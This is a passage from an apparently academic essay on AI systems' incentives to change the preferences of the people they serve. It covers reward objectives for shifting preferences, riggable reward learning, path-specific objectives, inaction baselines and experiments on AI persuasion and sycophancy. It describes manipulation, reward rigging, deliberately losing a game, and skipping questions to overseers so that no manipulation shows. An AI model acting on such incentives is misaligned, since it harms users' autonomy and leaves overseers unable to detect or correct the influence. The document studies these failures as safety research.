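A stronger objection from the natural Bob would only delay this. If he gave the first exposure −10,000, the gains from influence would still outweigh it from the 113th step. We could let his objection grow with the number of steps, so that the gains never outweighed it. But then, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the influenced Bob could raise his own numbers too, and each would keep trying to outweigh the other.

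Real-time reward can even favour an action that the person opposes in every cognitive state. In another of their examples, a person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 in her original state, and 25 and 20 in her changed state, so she always prefers inaction. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, but a system that influences her at every step except the last earns 185, because her changed self rates both options higher. If we subtract 20 from both of the changed self's ratings, her ranking stays the same but the incentive to influence her disappears. The result therefore depends on putting two selves on one scale, which is as hard here as it was for Pettigrew's police recruit.

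**Final reward** scores every step by the preferences the person ends up with. The argument for it is that people are often better at judging an experience once it is over. Carroll and colleagues compare it to standard RLHF, since a rater judges an answer after reading all of it. The comparison is loose because it treats each word or part of a word as a step that might change the rater's mind, and assumes that raters start every answer in the same cognitive state.

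Under final reward, influencing Bob earns the system more reward even if there is only one step. If the system shows him theories, the influenced Bob looks back and gives the step 100, whereas the natural Bob gives it 10 if the system does nothing. Similarly, training may reward an answer for anything that makes the rater approve of it, including flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. Final reward does better in the clickbait example, where misleading headlines disappoint a reader. Once disillusioned, she favours proper news, so the system provides it.

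**Initial reward** uses the preferences the person had at the beginning. It corresponds to learning a reward model and then training a system on it over a long interaction. Carroll and colleagues also match it to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's preferences from their behavior, provided that giving the demonstrations doesn't change those preferences.

This objective protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it favours keeping him one, and if he recovers by chance, it favours influencing him back into conspiracy theories. Retraining on new feedback may not help because, once influenced, Bob will say he wants more of the same. Similarly, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

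A system that serves someone's initial preferences can have a reason to change them, as the example of the reluctant poet shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him, and his initial preferences favour this. Once he is a poet, though, he will dislike the life. The assistant that best serves his ambition therefore replaces it with an aversion, and then has to keep him writing. In the paper's example, Derek the poet rates each step of his life −10. A rating of −1,000 wouldn't change what the objective favours, because his later judgements don't count.

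Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows the mechanism clearly, though they admit it is rather implausible. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough to aim for three. Since two is what he originally wanted, the outcome scores 0, the best possible score, under his initial preferences. It scores −5 under the preferences he has once he is anxious.

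**Myopic reward** counts only the present step, so the system gains nothing from changing the person's later judgements. Carroll and colleagues match it to most of the recommender systems in use in 2024, citing Thorburn (2022) for how those systems worked. They also compare it to standard RLHF, treating a whole answer as a single step. RLHF can therefore count as final reward or myopic reward, depending on what we call a step.

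A myopic system leaves the natural Bob alone but keeps showing theories to the influenced Bob. It also chooses clickbait, which attracts a reader now but loses her trust later. In that case, the influence happens because the system ignores the future. A myopic system will also be worse at anything that takes planning, such as teaching a course.

**Privileged reward** uses one cognitive state, θ*, that the designers consider correct. Examples include Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition and methods that try to remove cognitive biases from feedback. The result is good if the designers choose well, but they have to justify their choice, and the poet's case arises again if θ* is Derek's ambition.

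Developers may end up with a privileged reward by accident. If a reward model has no information about which people, or which of their cognitive states, produced its data, it learns a mixture of preferences that may not match anyone's. Carroll and colleagues cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) that, under certain assumptions, RLHF combines different users' preferences in the same way as the Borda count. As in the example of the man with three job options, adding an option can change which of two jobs the Borda count ranks higher.

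No objective that relies only on these numbers can handle every case well. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. If the system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, using one such objective for both means treating one of them wrongly. Three further objectives in the paper use what would happen without the system, but they have their own problems.

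### Changing the planning horizon

The planning horizon is the number of steps over which a system maximises reward. Some researchers recommend short horizons, since influencing people takes time to pay off. Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues supports this advice for real-time reward. It applies to a DR-MDP with these features:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and chance plays no part in what follows from an action.
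- The person has two cognitive states and starts in the original one.
- She changes only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular state, which it is able to reach.
- Once changed, she can't change back.

Suppose that some policy, starting just after the change, earns a higher long-run average reward per step than any policy that never changes her, by some positive margin. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that is optimal under real-time reward changes her.

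The proof relies on the fact that the system needs a fixed number of steps to reach the right state and influence her, so it can lose only a fixed amount of reward in doing so. If it loses 500 and each later step earns 2 more than it would have otherwise, the system recovers the loss after 250 of those steps and gains reward overall if the horizon is longer.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for influence incentives, but they can also exist in cases it doesn't cover. It doesn't cover Bob's case, for example, because he can change back. The theorem also doesn't show whether the influence is bad, since a tutor that gives a pupil a lasting love of mathematics might meet its conditions. Because it compares average rewards before and after the change, it assumes that the two selves' rewards are on a common scale.

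A short horizon can prevent some influence, either because the system doesn't have time to carry it out or because the gains don't have time to outweigh the initial losses. But it can also leave long-term harm uncounted, as with clickbait. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which both effects occur. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing the person earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on.

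| Horizon | Total from influencing | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 |
| 6 steps | 10 | 6 |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 |

Influence is optimal for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and for no others. In a more contrived example, it is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd.

A designer who knew these figures could choose a horizon of 5 or 16 steps. But real systems can influence people in many ways, and each may increase reward over a different range of horizons. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which increases reward immediately. But a longer horizon might let a system learn to increase reward by getting users addicted, which takes more steps. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a possibility and say it is still unclear whether real recommender systems find such strategies.

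It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. If the company repeatedly uses the system, collects new data and improves the predictions until they are accurate enough, the system's choices will approach those of one that plans the whole session, even though picking one video at a time looks myopic. In practice the predictions have errors, users change and other filters affect what people see, so nobody knows how close the choices get.

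### Rigging what the system learns

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers already know every reward function and how people move between them. A system may instead have to learn what people want while acting on what it has learned so far. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies how such a system could influence what it learns.

The main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which career to aim for and treats the answer as final. Reward is easier to earn in banking, which gives 10, than in medicine, which gives 1.

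A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function, given everything the system has done and observed. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities could come from treating the correct reward function as a fact about the environment and the observations as evidence about it. The process is riggable if the system's choice of policy can change the expected result of its learning, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. Whether the child's way of learning is uninfluenceable or riggable depends on what the parents are likely to say.

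| What the parents will say | Type of learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each says either with equal probability, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career |
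| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the correct reward function is already a fact, the system can change its beliefs by looking for evidence about it, but can't expect to move them in a chosen direction. The converse is only partly true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, we can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same optimal policies, if we allow a large enough set of possible environments. But the constructed process may use strange reward functions, such as one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's, so the theorem doesn't show that the original process was learning a real fact about the child's career.

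Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and the system is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Either way, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. Reversing the reward is still the best policy, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

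With a riggable process, a system may accept a loss by every standard it could end up with. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses 1 point under both reward functions. The system will still ask her, because that scores 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father scores 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the optimal policy is certain to do worse than some alternative by all of them.

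They also trained simple systems on a small grid containing the two parents, a pile of money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. They compared the ordinary learner with one that treated whatever the mother would say as correct, whether or not it had asked her.

- When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary learner made a pointless trip to the mother before collecting the money. It earned 9.5, and the comparison system, which went straight to the money, earned 9.9.
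- When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided asking. Until it asked, its reward was half the banker's and half the doctor's, so going straight to the money gave it 4.9 by its own count. By the mother's answer it earned −0.1, and the comparison system earned 0.9.
- When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the mother's answer, compared with 5.0 for the comparison system.

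The grid is tiny and the mother is defined as correct, so these results show how the failures work, not how common they are. Refusing to ask seems the most worrying of the three failures because the system never says anything to either parent, so people looking for manipulation would find none.

The obvious remedy is to require uninfluenceable learning. For example, we could tell a system to maximise the reward function that someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago, which it cannot change. This would not work with whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, because the system could write the contents itself. We could also tell the system to maximise the reward function that someone would have written if it had never been switched on, which makes a world without the system the reference point.

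A serious drawback of the sealed envelope is that nobody can correct it. Developers use human feedback largely because their first attempt to specify a reward is often wrong and people need a chance to fix it. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process humans can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, developers have to define a great deal rigorously in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of asking and of parents, or the system might count a forged letter as an answer.

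Uninfluenceable learning also gives less protection than its name suggests. It formalises independence from influence, since the system can't alter the standard it is judged by. But Derek's assistant can't alter what he wanted at the beginning either, and it still turns him into a poet who hates poetry. A system that can't influence its reward function can therefore still have an incentive to influence the person. The designers also have to decide which fact the system should learn. The assistant can't change what Alice wanted in January or what she would have wanted in June without it, and these two facts may favour different meals.

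### Feedback from a changing society

The more recent *Constructive Alignment* adopts the DR-MDP and agrees that it leaves alignment undetermined until we say which of a person's changing preferences count. It regards influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself, so it proposes regulating influence rather than eliminating it. Its limits on how far and how fast preferences may diverge from a baseline would slow Bob's conversion. But if the objective within those limits were still real-time reward, the system would gain by using all the influence they allowed.

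Carroll and colleagues suggested that a DR-MDP could also describe a whole society, with the reward function representing its members' combined preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a population whose values change through cultural drift, generational turnover or sudden shifts in circumstances. It criticises personalised assistants for aiming at the preferences they currently infer, which ignores changes in both the user and society. It also describes a feedback loop in which a system's recommendations affect the data used to train later versions, making users more alike and serving them less well.

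These two concerns conflict. Suppose 55 of a company's 100 users want its assistant to be frank and 45 want it to be tactful, and the company trains each new version to suit the majority. If tact is easier to provide, a version that persuades six users to prefer tact makes the next version's task easier. This way of learning is riggable under Armstrong and colleagues' definition. The company could prevent the problem by always using the results of its first survey, but then the assistant would stay frank even if a new generation came to prefer tact for reasons of its own. If the company surveys users again each year, it will detect that change along with any change the assistant has caused, but it won't be able to distinguish the two from the survey results alone.

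## Using a world without the system as the baseline

The company could separate its assistant's effects from other changes if it knew what the same users would want by now had they never used it. Those preferences are an attractive standard because the system can't alter what people would want in a world where it doesn't act. Unlike the preferences people started with, they can also develop as people grow older or meet new ideas.

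### Three objectives that compare with inaction

Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe three objectives of this kind for a DR-MDP. All three refer to the policy of always doing nothing ("inaction"). As before, θ(t) is the person's cognitive state at step t, and r(t, θ) is how someone in state θ values that step.

Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then under inaction. Each possible state counts in proportion to its probability, so the system maximises the expected value of

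Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ(t) = θ | inaction) × r(t, θ).

Suppose that without the system, a reader would by now have a 70 per cent chance of preferring long articles and a 30 per cent chance of preferring short ones. If she would give today's article 10 if she preferred long articles and 0 if she preferred short ones, the article scores 7, whatever she actually thinks of it.

Constrained real-time reward uses the preferences the person actually has at each time, so the formula is Σ r(t, θ(t)). The system chooses the policy that scores best, but only from those that give every sequence of cognitive states the same probability as inaction would, so it can't influence the person.

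ParetoUD, in which UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", permits influence if all the person's possible selves accept the result. Let V(π, θ) be the expected total Σ r(t, θ) under policy π when someone in state θ judges every step. A policy passes if

V(π, θ) ≥ V(inaction, θ) for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass the test, the system picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy does better by one θ and at least as well by all the others. The test generalises Pettigrew's proposed condition for nudges, that the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after being nudged.

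Carroll and colleagues worked out what each objective favours in their examples. Where several policies tied, they listed the one that seemed least desirable.

| Example | Natural-shifts reward | Constrained real-time reward | ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the conspiracy theories | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Derek, the reluctant poet | Push him into poetry | Do nothing | Do nothing |
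| The reader and the clickbait | Clickbait | Proper news (the default) | Proper news (the default) |
| Diana and the AI trainer | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| The man who drinks too little water | Make him anxious | Do nothing | Make him anxious |

Natural-shifts reward goes wrong with Derek for the same reason as initial reward, because without the assistant he would still dream of poetry. The clickbait case is odder, because a reader who had seen only proper news would still trust headlines and would enjoy a sensational one. The system therefore keeps serving clickbait to a woman who no longer trusts it, scoring each headline by how she would have reacted if she had seen only proper news.

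The constraint in the second objective prevents both results, but it also rules out much else. A cognitive state includes beliefs, so a literal reading of the constraint would forbid an assistant from telling Alice when her train leaves. Designers could leave beliefs out of the cognitive state if they could separate beliefs from preferences.

### Why ParetoUD often permits only inaction

Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories on n of H steps. The natural Bob gives each of those steps −100 and every other step 10, so his total is 10(H − n) − 100n = 10H − 110n, compared with 10H under inaction. A policy therefore passes only if n is 0, however much the influenced Bob would enjoy the theories. In general, if any reachable self ranks inaction strictly above everything else, only inaction passes.

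ParetoUD does permit action when the selves agree on what is worst. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all rank being stuck last, so ParetoUD permits the system to persuade Taylor to take up either career, but doesn't determine which.

But a self can block a policy even if the system would never bring that self about. Suppose the system could also turn Taylor into a recluse who thinks any job is worse than staying put. The recluse is reachable, so neither career passes any longer. A more persuasive system can reach more selves, any of which might veto an action, so fewer actions are permitted. Some people will welcome that as a limit on persuasive machines, but it also means that a system's power to do harm in one way can stop it from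 helping in another.

The case of the man who drinks too little water shows the opposite fault. Each of his possible selves rates drinking two units at least as highly as drinking one, so making him anxious enough to drink two passes the test. The anxiety harms him, but that harm depends on which self he is, not on how much he drinks, so it is the same on both sides of each self's comparison and cancels out. ParetoUD uses only each self's preferences between outcomes, so it doesn't count how bad it is to be that self.

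ParetoUD nevertheless comes closer to neutrality than the other objectives. It ignores the content of the preferences, gives every reachable self the same veto, and needs no common scale between selves. The system can't change the verdict by changing the person, because the list of reachable selves doesn't depend on what the system does. Where the selves disagree, however, the result depends on treating inaction as the default, which any or all of them may not have chosen.

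### Estimating how a recommender changes people

Natural-shifts reward resembles the objectives in two papers from April 2022, both of which took recommender systems as their main example. In the first, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argued that a company should predict how a new recommender will change its users before releasing it. Their method has three steps:

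1. The company collects records of the lists it showed people and the items they picked.
2. It trains a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences from her history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices. Training adjusts the network until the choices its estimates imply match the real ones.
3. To test a new recommender, the company lets it offer a list to a simulated user, draws a choice from the network's prediction, adds both to her history and repeats. Many such runs show where her preferences are likely to go.

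The company then needs to know which changes should worry it. The researchers defined "safe shifts" as changes that designers trust not to be especially harmful, and proposed flagging any recommender that takes people far from them. One candidate was no change at all, which they called very crude, and the other was the change that random recommendations would produce. They would have preferred to use a person who could see all available content and fully control how her tastes developed, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

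They measured how far a preference shift was from a safe one by comparing how much people valued the items they chose with how much they would have valued the same items after a safe shift. If a user's chosen videos are worth a total of 7 to her, but would have been worth 2 to her after random recommendations, the distance is 5.

The test used simulated users, because researchers can't check estimates of real people's preferences against the truth. Each user's preferences were represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. At each step the users moved towards more convenient preferences, as in the theory of chosen preferences by Bernheim and colleagues. The researchers also made users more predictable when their preferences were around 80 and 270 degrees, so that a recommender would get more engagement by moving them there. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten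 steps each.

One experiment compared myopic recommenders with ones that planned ahead, training each kind with and without a penalty. The penalised versions were trained to serve users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences users would have had with random recommendations, all weighted equally.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
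|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead produced the most engagement and drove users into one small region of the circle. The items they ended up choosing had zero value by their initial preferences and negative value by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. The paper calls this drop slight, though few companies would agree. The high sum in the last row is expected, because that recommender was trained to maximise it. It shows that the training worked, but not whether the sum is a good measure of what users should get.

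Those figures rely on full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers instead used the network's estimates to train and judge the recommenders that planned ahead, the penalised one still scored higher. But the network estimated the unpenalised one's sum at 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36, while its estimate for the penalised one was nearly right (15.15 against 15.52). An error in that direction is worrying because it overrates the recommender that changes people most.

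The random recommender also changed people's preferences. They stayed fairly spread out but drifted in the opposite direction to the other recommenders' push. So the "natural" course was itself the effect of a particular way of choosing content.

### Cutting the route through people's preferences

The other paper, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), proposes a way to remove a system's incentive to change people. It deals with "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, where it is hard to say what we want and easy to do harm through deliberate influence. If the system has nothing to gain from altering users' beliefs, designers don't have to specify which beliefs users should hold.

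The method uses a causal influence diagram, which shows a system's decision as a square, its reward as a diamond, and causal influence as arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to read from such a diagram which parts of the world a system could have an incentive to control. When there is a single decision, the system can have an incentive to control any part of the world that lies on a chain of arrows from the decision to the reward. A recommender's diagram has two kinds of chain, and a path-specific objective changes one of them.

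| Objective | Chain through preferences | Chain through everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Action → preferences → reward | Action → rest of the world → reward |
| Path-specific | Default action → preferences → reward | Action → rest of the world → reward |

The system still takes preferences into account, since people click on what they like. But when it compares two actions, it calculates the reward for each as if preferences would develop as they would after some default action. Both actions then lead to the same preferences in the calculation, so neither can score higher by changing them.

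Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a man is standing on it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates every reward as if the man stayed on the path. The short path then seems blocked, so the agent takes the long one. If the man falls in for some other reason, though, the agent starts its next calculation with him in the river and takes the short path.

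They also tried the method on simulated readers who become more interested in whatever topics they see. It slowed the drift in the readers' preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. But a random recommender caused some drift too. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, which changes them even if the system gains nothing from it. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that removing the incentive is enough only where the delicate part of the world is "stable", so that accidental side effects are unlikely to be bad. They admit that stability is hard to prove.

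The method is also hard to check on real people. Beyond a single step, no experiment can identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions, because that would require observing someone who received the system's recommendations but whose preferences developed as if she hadn't.

Later researchers kept the comparison but trusted it less. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues doubted that real settings are stable and counted side effects as influence, partly because of the simulated readers. The more recent *Constructive Alignment* lets people diverge from a baseline by a limited amount.

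### Which world without the system

"Without the system" has a fairly clear meaning for a product that nobody has used yet, but a less clear one for a product already in use. Suppose a woman has used a video site every day for ten years. On a scale from 0 to 10, her interest in politics was 3 when she joined and is 8 now. It would be 4 now if she had never joined, and it would fall to 6 within a year if she left today. Nozick asked whether a victim's baseline is where she was or where she was heading. Here the site has also changed where she is heading, so the baseline could be 3, 4 or 6. It could be a different number if her friends left the site too.

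Researchers who study whether social media platforms amplify certain content also need a baseline, and they haven't agreed on one. The most common choice may be a feed in reverse chronological order, but some have used other recommenders, random recommendations or no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat proper news as inaction because a site that ranked items by users' votes would probably show it. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If they had treated clickbait as inaction, the reader's loss of trust would have been part of her natural course.

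The baseline is harder to choose for chat assistants. A recommender that picks at random still gives people something to watch, but random replies from an assistant would be useless. If the assistant stays silent, its user will ask a friend, a search engine or another assistant.

One reply is to reconstruct the past. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in their recommender study that earlier recommenders have already shaped a platform's users, and they sketch a way to correct for this with two networks. The first uses a user's later choices to estimate her initial preferences, and the second predicts the preferences she would have developed from there with a different recommender. This could help with the woman on the video site if the company kept its records and has the right model of how she chooses, but it couldn't recover what she would have been like with no screen in the house.

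At each decision, a stepwise baseline compares an action with a default from that moment on, starting from the person as she now is, so nobody needs to imagine the last ten years without the site. Path-specific objectives in effect use a stepwise baseline, because Farquhar and colleagues calculate the default from the current state.

The drawback of a stepwise baseline is that it incorporates whatever has already happened. Suppose a random error shows the natural Bob a conspiracy theory and he becomes a believer. With a baseline fixed at the start, the system would still use the preferences of the Bob who hates such theories, so it would stop showing them. With a stepwise baseline, it uses the believer's preferences, which give another theory 100 and inaction −100, so it shows him another. He is still a believer at the next step, so the same calculation applies and the system keeps him converted,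 even though it gained nothing by converting him. Small side effects can also add up. If each week's recommendations move someone 1 point from where she began that week, the comparison never shows more than 1 point, even though she has moved 52 points after a year.

### Other influences in the baseline

A world without one system still contains other influences, such as advertisers, cults and rival products. Suppose that without the assistant Bob would spend his evenings on a forum and become a conspiracy theorist after the first step, whereas an assistant that talked to him about other subjects would keep him as he is. Suppose also that he rates those other subjects as he rated inaction before, at 10 in his natural state and −100 as a believer. Over three steps, natural-shifts reward gives the conspiracy theories −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and the other subjects 10 − 100 − 100 = −190, so the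 assistant would maximize it by promoting the conspiracy theories itself. Under constrained real-time reward, keeping Bob off the forum would count as influence and be forbidden. Under ParetoUD, Bob as a believer could veto the conversations about other subjects if he would rather have had the forum.

A company could use this baseline as an excuse. The maker of an addictive app might point out that a rival would have addicted the same people. Kamm's careless driver can't reduce what he owes by pointing to a plane crash that played no part in his driving, and the app's maker seems to be in much the same position.

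This problem will grow as AI becomes part of ordinary life. Suppose five companies offer assistants, and each assistant makes its users equally fond of short, confident answers. If any one assistant vanished, its users would switch to another and develop the same taste. Each assistant's users therefore have the preferences they would have had without it, even though the five assistants together have changed everybody. We could compare all five with a world without AI, but evidence about that world would have to come from people who avoid AI, who are unusual, or from a time before it spread. Using the earlier time would tie the standard to old preferences, which the natural course was meant to avoid.

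### Measuring the baseline with a holdout group

A company could measure a baseline by withholding its assistant from a random group of people, called a holdout group. In the earlier example, 55 per cent of users wanted a frank assistant and 45 per cent a tactful one. Suppose that a year later only 49 per cent of users want frankness, compared with 53 per cent of the holdout group. About 2 points of the 6-point fall would have happened anyway, and the assistant accounts for the other 4. If the company sets its policy by the holdout group, the assistant stays frank, as most people would have wanted without it. If a new generation comes to prefer tact for reasons unrelated to the assistant, that change will appear in the holdout group too.

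A holdout group provides much better evidence than a simulation, but it only gives an average for the group and doesn't show what Alice in particular would have wanted. If the assistant pushes ten people towards tact and ten others towards frankness, the percentage of people who prefer each stays the same. People in the holdout group also talk to users, read what the assistant helped to write and may subscribe to a competitor, so the comparison will probably understate the assistant's effect. The company also has to recruit people who have never used the assistant, because someone who has just lost it after five years is in a different position from someone who never had it.

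### Inaction as a safeguard

Even with a perfectly measured baseline, natural-shifts reward and constrained real-time reward don't credit a system for improving on it. Leah's teacher turned a bored nine-year-old into someone who sings for pleasure. Natural-shifts reward would evaluate those years using the preferences Leah would have had without the teacher, and by those preferences the singing would be tedious. Constrained real-time reward would have forbidden the lessons. Carroll and colleagues criticize both objectives for this, and note that beneficial influence may be the main reason for building a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

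The best reply is to stop treating inaction as the ideal and use it to decide which systems need review. The 2022 recommender study never claimed that random recommendations were good for people. It offered safe shifts as a region that designers had some reason to trust, and recommended a closer look at any system that took people outside it. A music teacher would prompt such a review in the first term, and the school would then have to defend the lessons on other grounds, such as whether the pupils know what is being done and can stop. ParetoUD can serve a similar purpose. If nothing but inaction passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

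An alarm can err on the side of caution because a false alarm leads to an investigation, not a ban. It is less useful when what would happen without the system is itself bad. If an assistant led Bob to the forum's theories exactly as fast as the forum would have, it would match the baseline at every step and never set off the alarm.

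## What experiments show about AI influence on users and raters

The main experiments so far are shorter than a year-long trial with a holdout group, and they usually compare one conversation with another. The comparison condition serves as the reference point. It may be a harmless chat, a human partner, a page of text or a chatbot with the opposite instructions, and this choice partly determines how much influence a system seems to have.

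Studies also differ in whether they measure people's beliefs, behaviour, preferences or ratings of the system. There is strong evidence that AI systems change beliefs, at least for a while, and that people give high ratings to systems that flatter them. There is less evidence about behaviour, and most claims about changed preferences are still inferences.

### Beliefs and attitudes

The largest of these trials tested political persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, so the reference point is what someone would think after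 a similar chat with no attempt to change their mind.

AI systems moved agreement about 13 points further than the control chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary online workers and 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters, who had picked the policies and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The human persuaders are another useful reference point, since people who don't hear a case from an AI system may hear it from a campaigner. The AI systems' effect was only 4.6 points when measured against the debaters.

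Whether someone agrees with a policy depends on what she wants and what she thinks the policy will do, and the AI systems seem to have mainly changed what people thought the policies would do. When the researchers made the systems write messages as short and slow as the debaters', their advantage over the debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and whether people felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. In principle, a standard based on informed preferences can deal with this kind of influence, because correcting the false claims should undo some of the shift.

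People's beliefs about their own conduct also change. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that sided with either that person or the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, people who got sycophantic replies felt more in the right than the others, by 2.07 and 1.55 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.03 points in the real ones. Telling readers that a reply came from a person rather than an AI system made no significant difference.

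The live chat's comparison condition makes the last figure hard to interpret. According to the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The 1.03 points therefore measure the difference between the effects of the two chatbots. The critical chatbot could have caused the whole difference, even if the flattering one changed nobody's mind.

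### Behaviour

The best evidence of changed behaviour involves real money. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked with an AI system, and others with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI system by about 21 pence. This is good evidence about what people do with a pound in the minutes after a conversation, but it provides little evidence about larger decisions.

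Most other results concern intentions. In the live chats about real conflicts, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about half a point less willing, on a seven-point scale, to apologise or put things right. Cheng and colleagues asked them straight after the chat, so we don't know how many would have apologised a week later.

Records of real conversations show people acting on a system's advice, but they have no comparison group. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, describes users who sent messages Claude had written for them and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". By their own account, Claude influenced what they did, but the records don't show what they would have sent without help, which might have been worse. Such cases also seem to be rare. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's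 view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

### Preferences

Preference change in the strict sense is harder to show because researchers have to rule out the possibility that people only learned something. Three trials from 2026 come close to measuring it.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if below 5. For other acts, a neutral chatbot talked about non-moral matters. Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Ratings that it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 among the 26 people who had given any low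 ratings. Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed.

The reference point here is the same person's judgement of other acts, which removes differences between people but not every difference between the acts. Extreme scores tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so this drift could look like the chatbot's influence. The acts in the neutral condition would have shown little of it because they started near the middle, averaging about 5.5. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. They measured verdicts on particular acts, such as a manager's promotion of a relative who performs badly, so a change in people's moral values can only be inferred. Someone may judge the manager less harshly because she has thought of an excuse for him, without caring any less about fairness.

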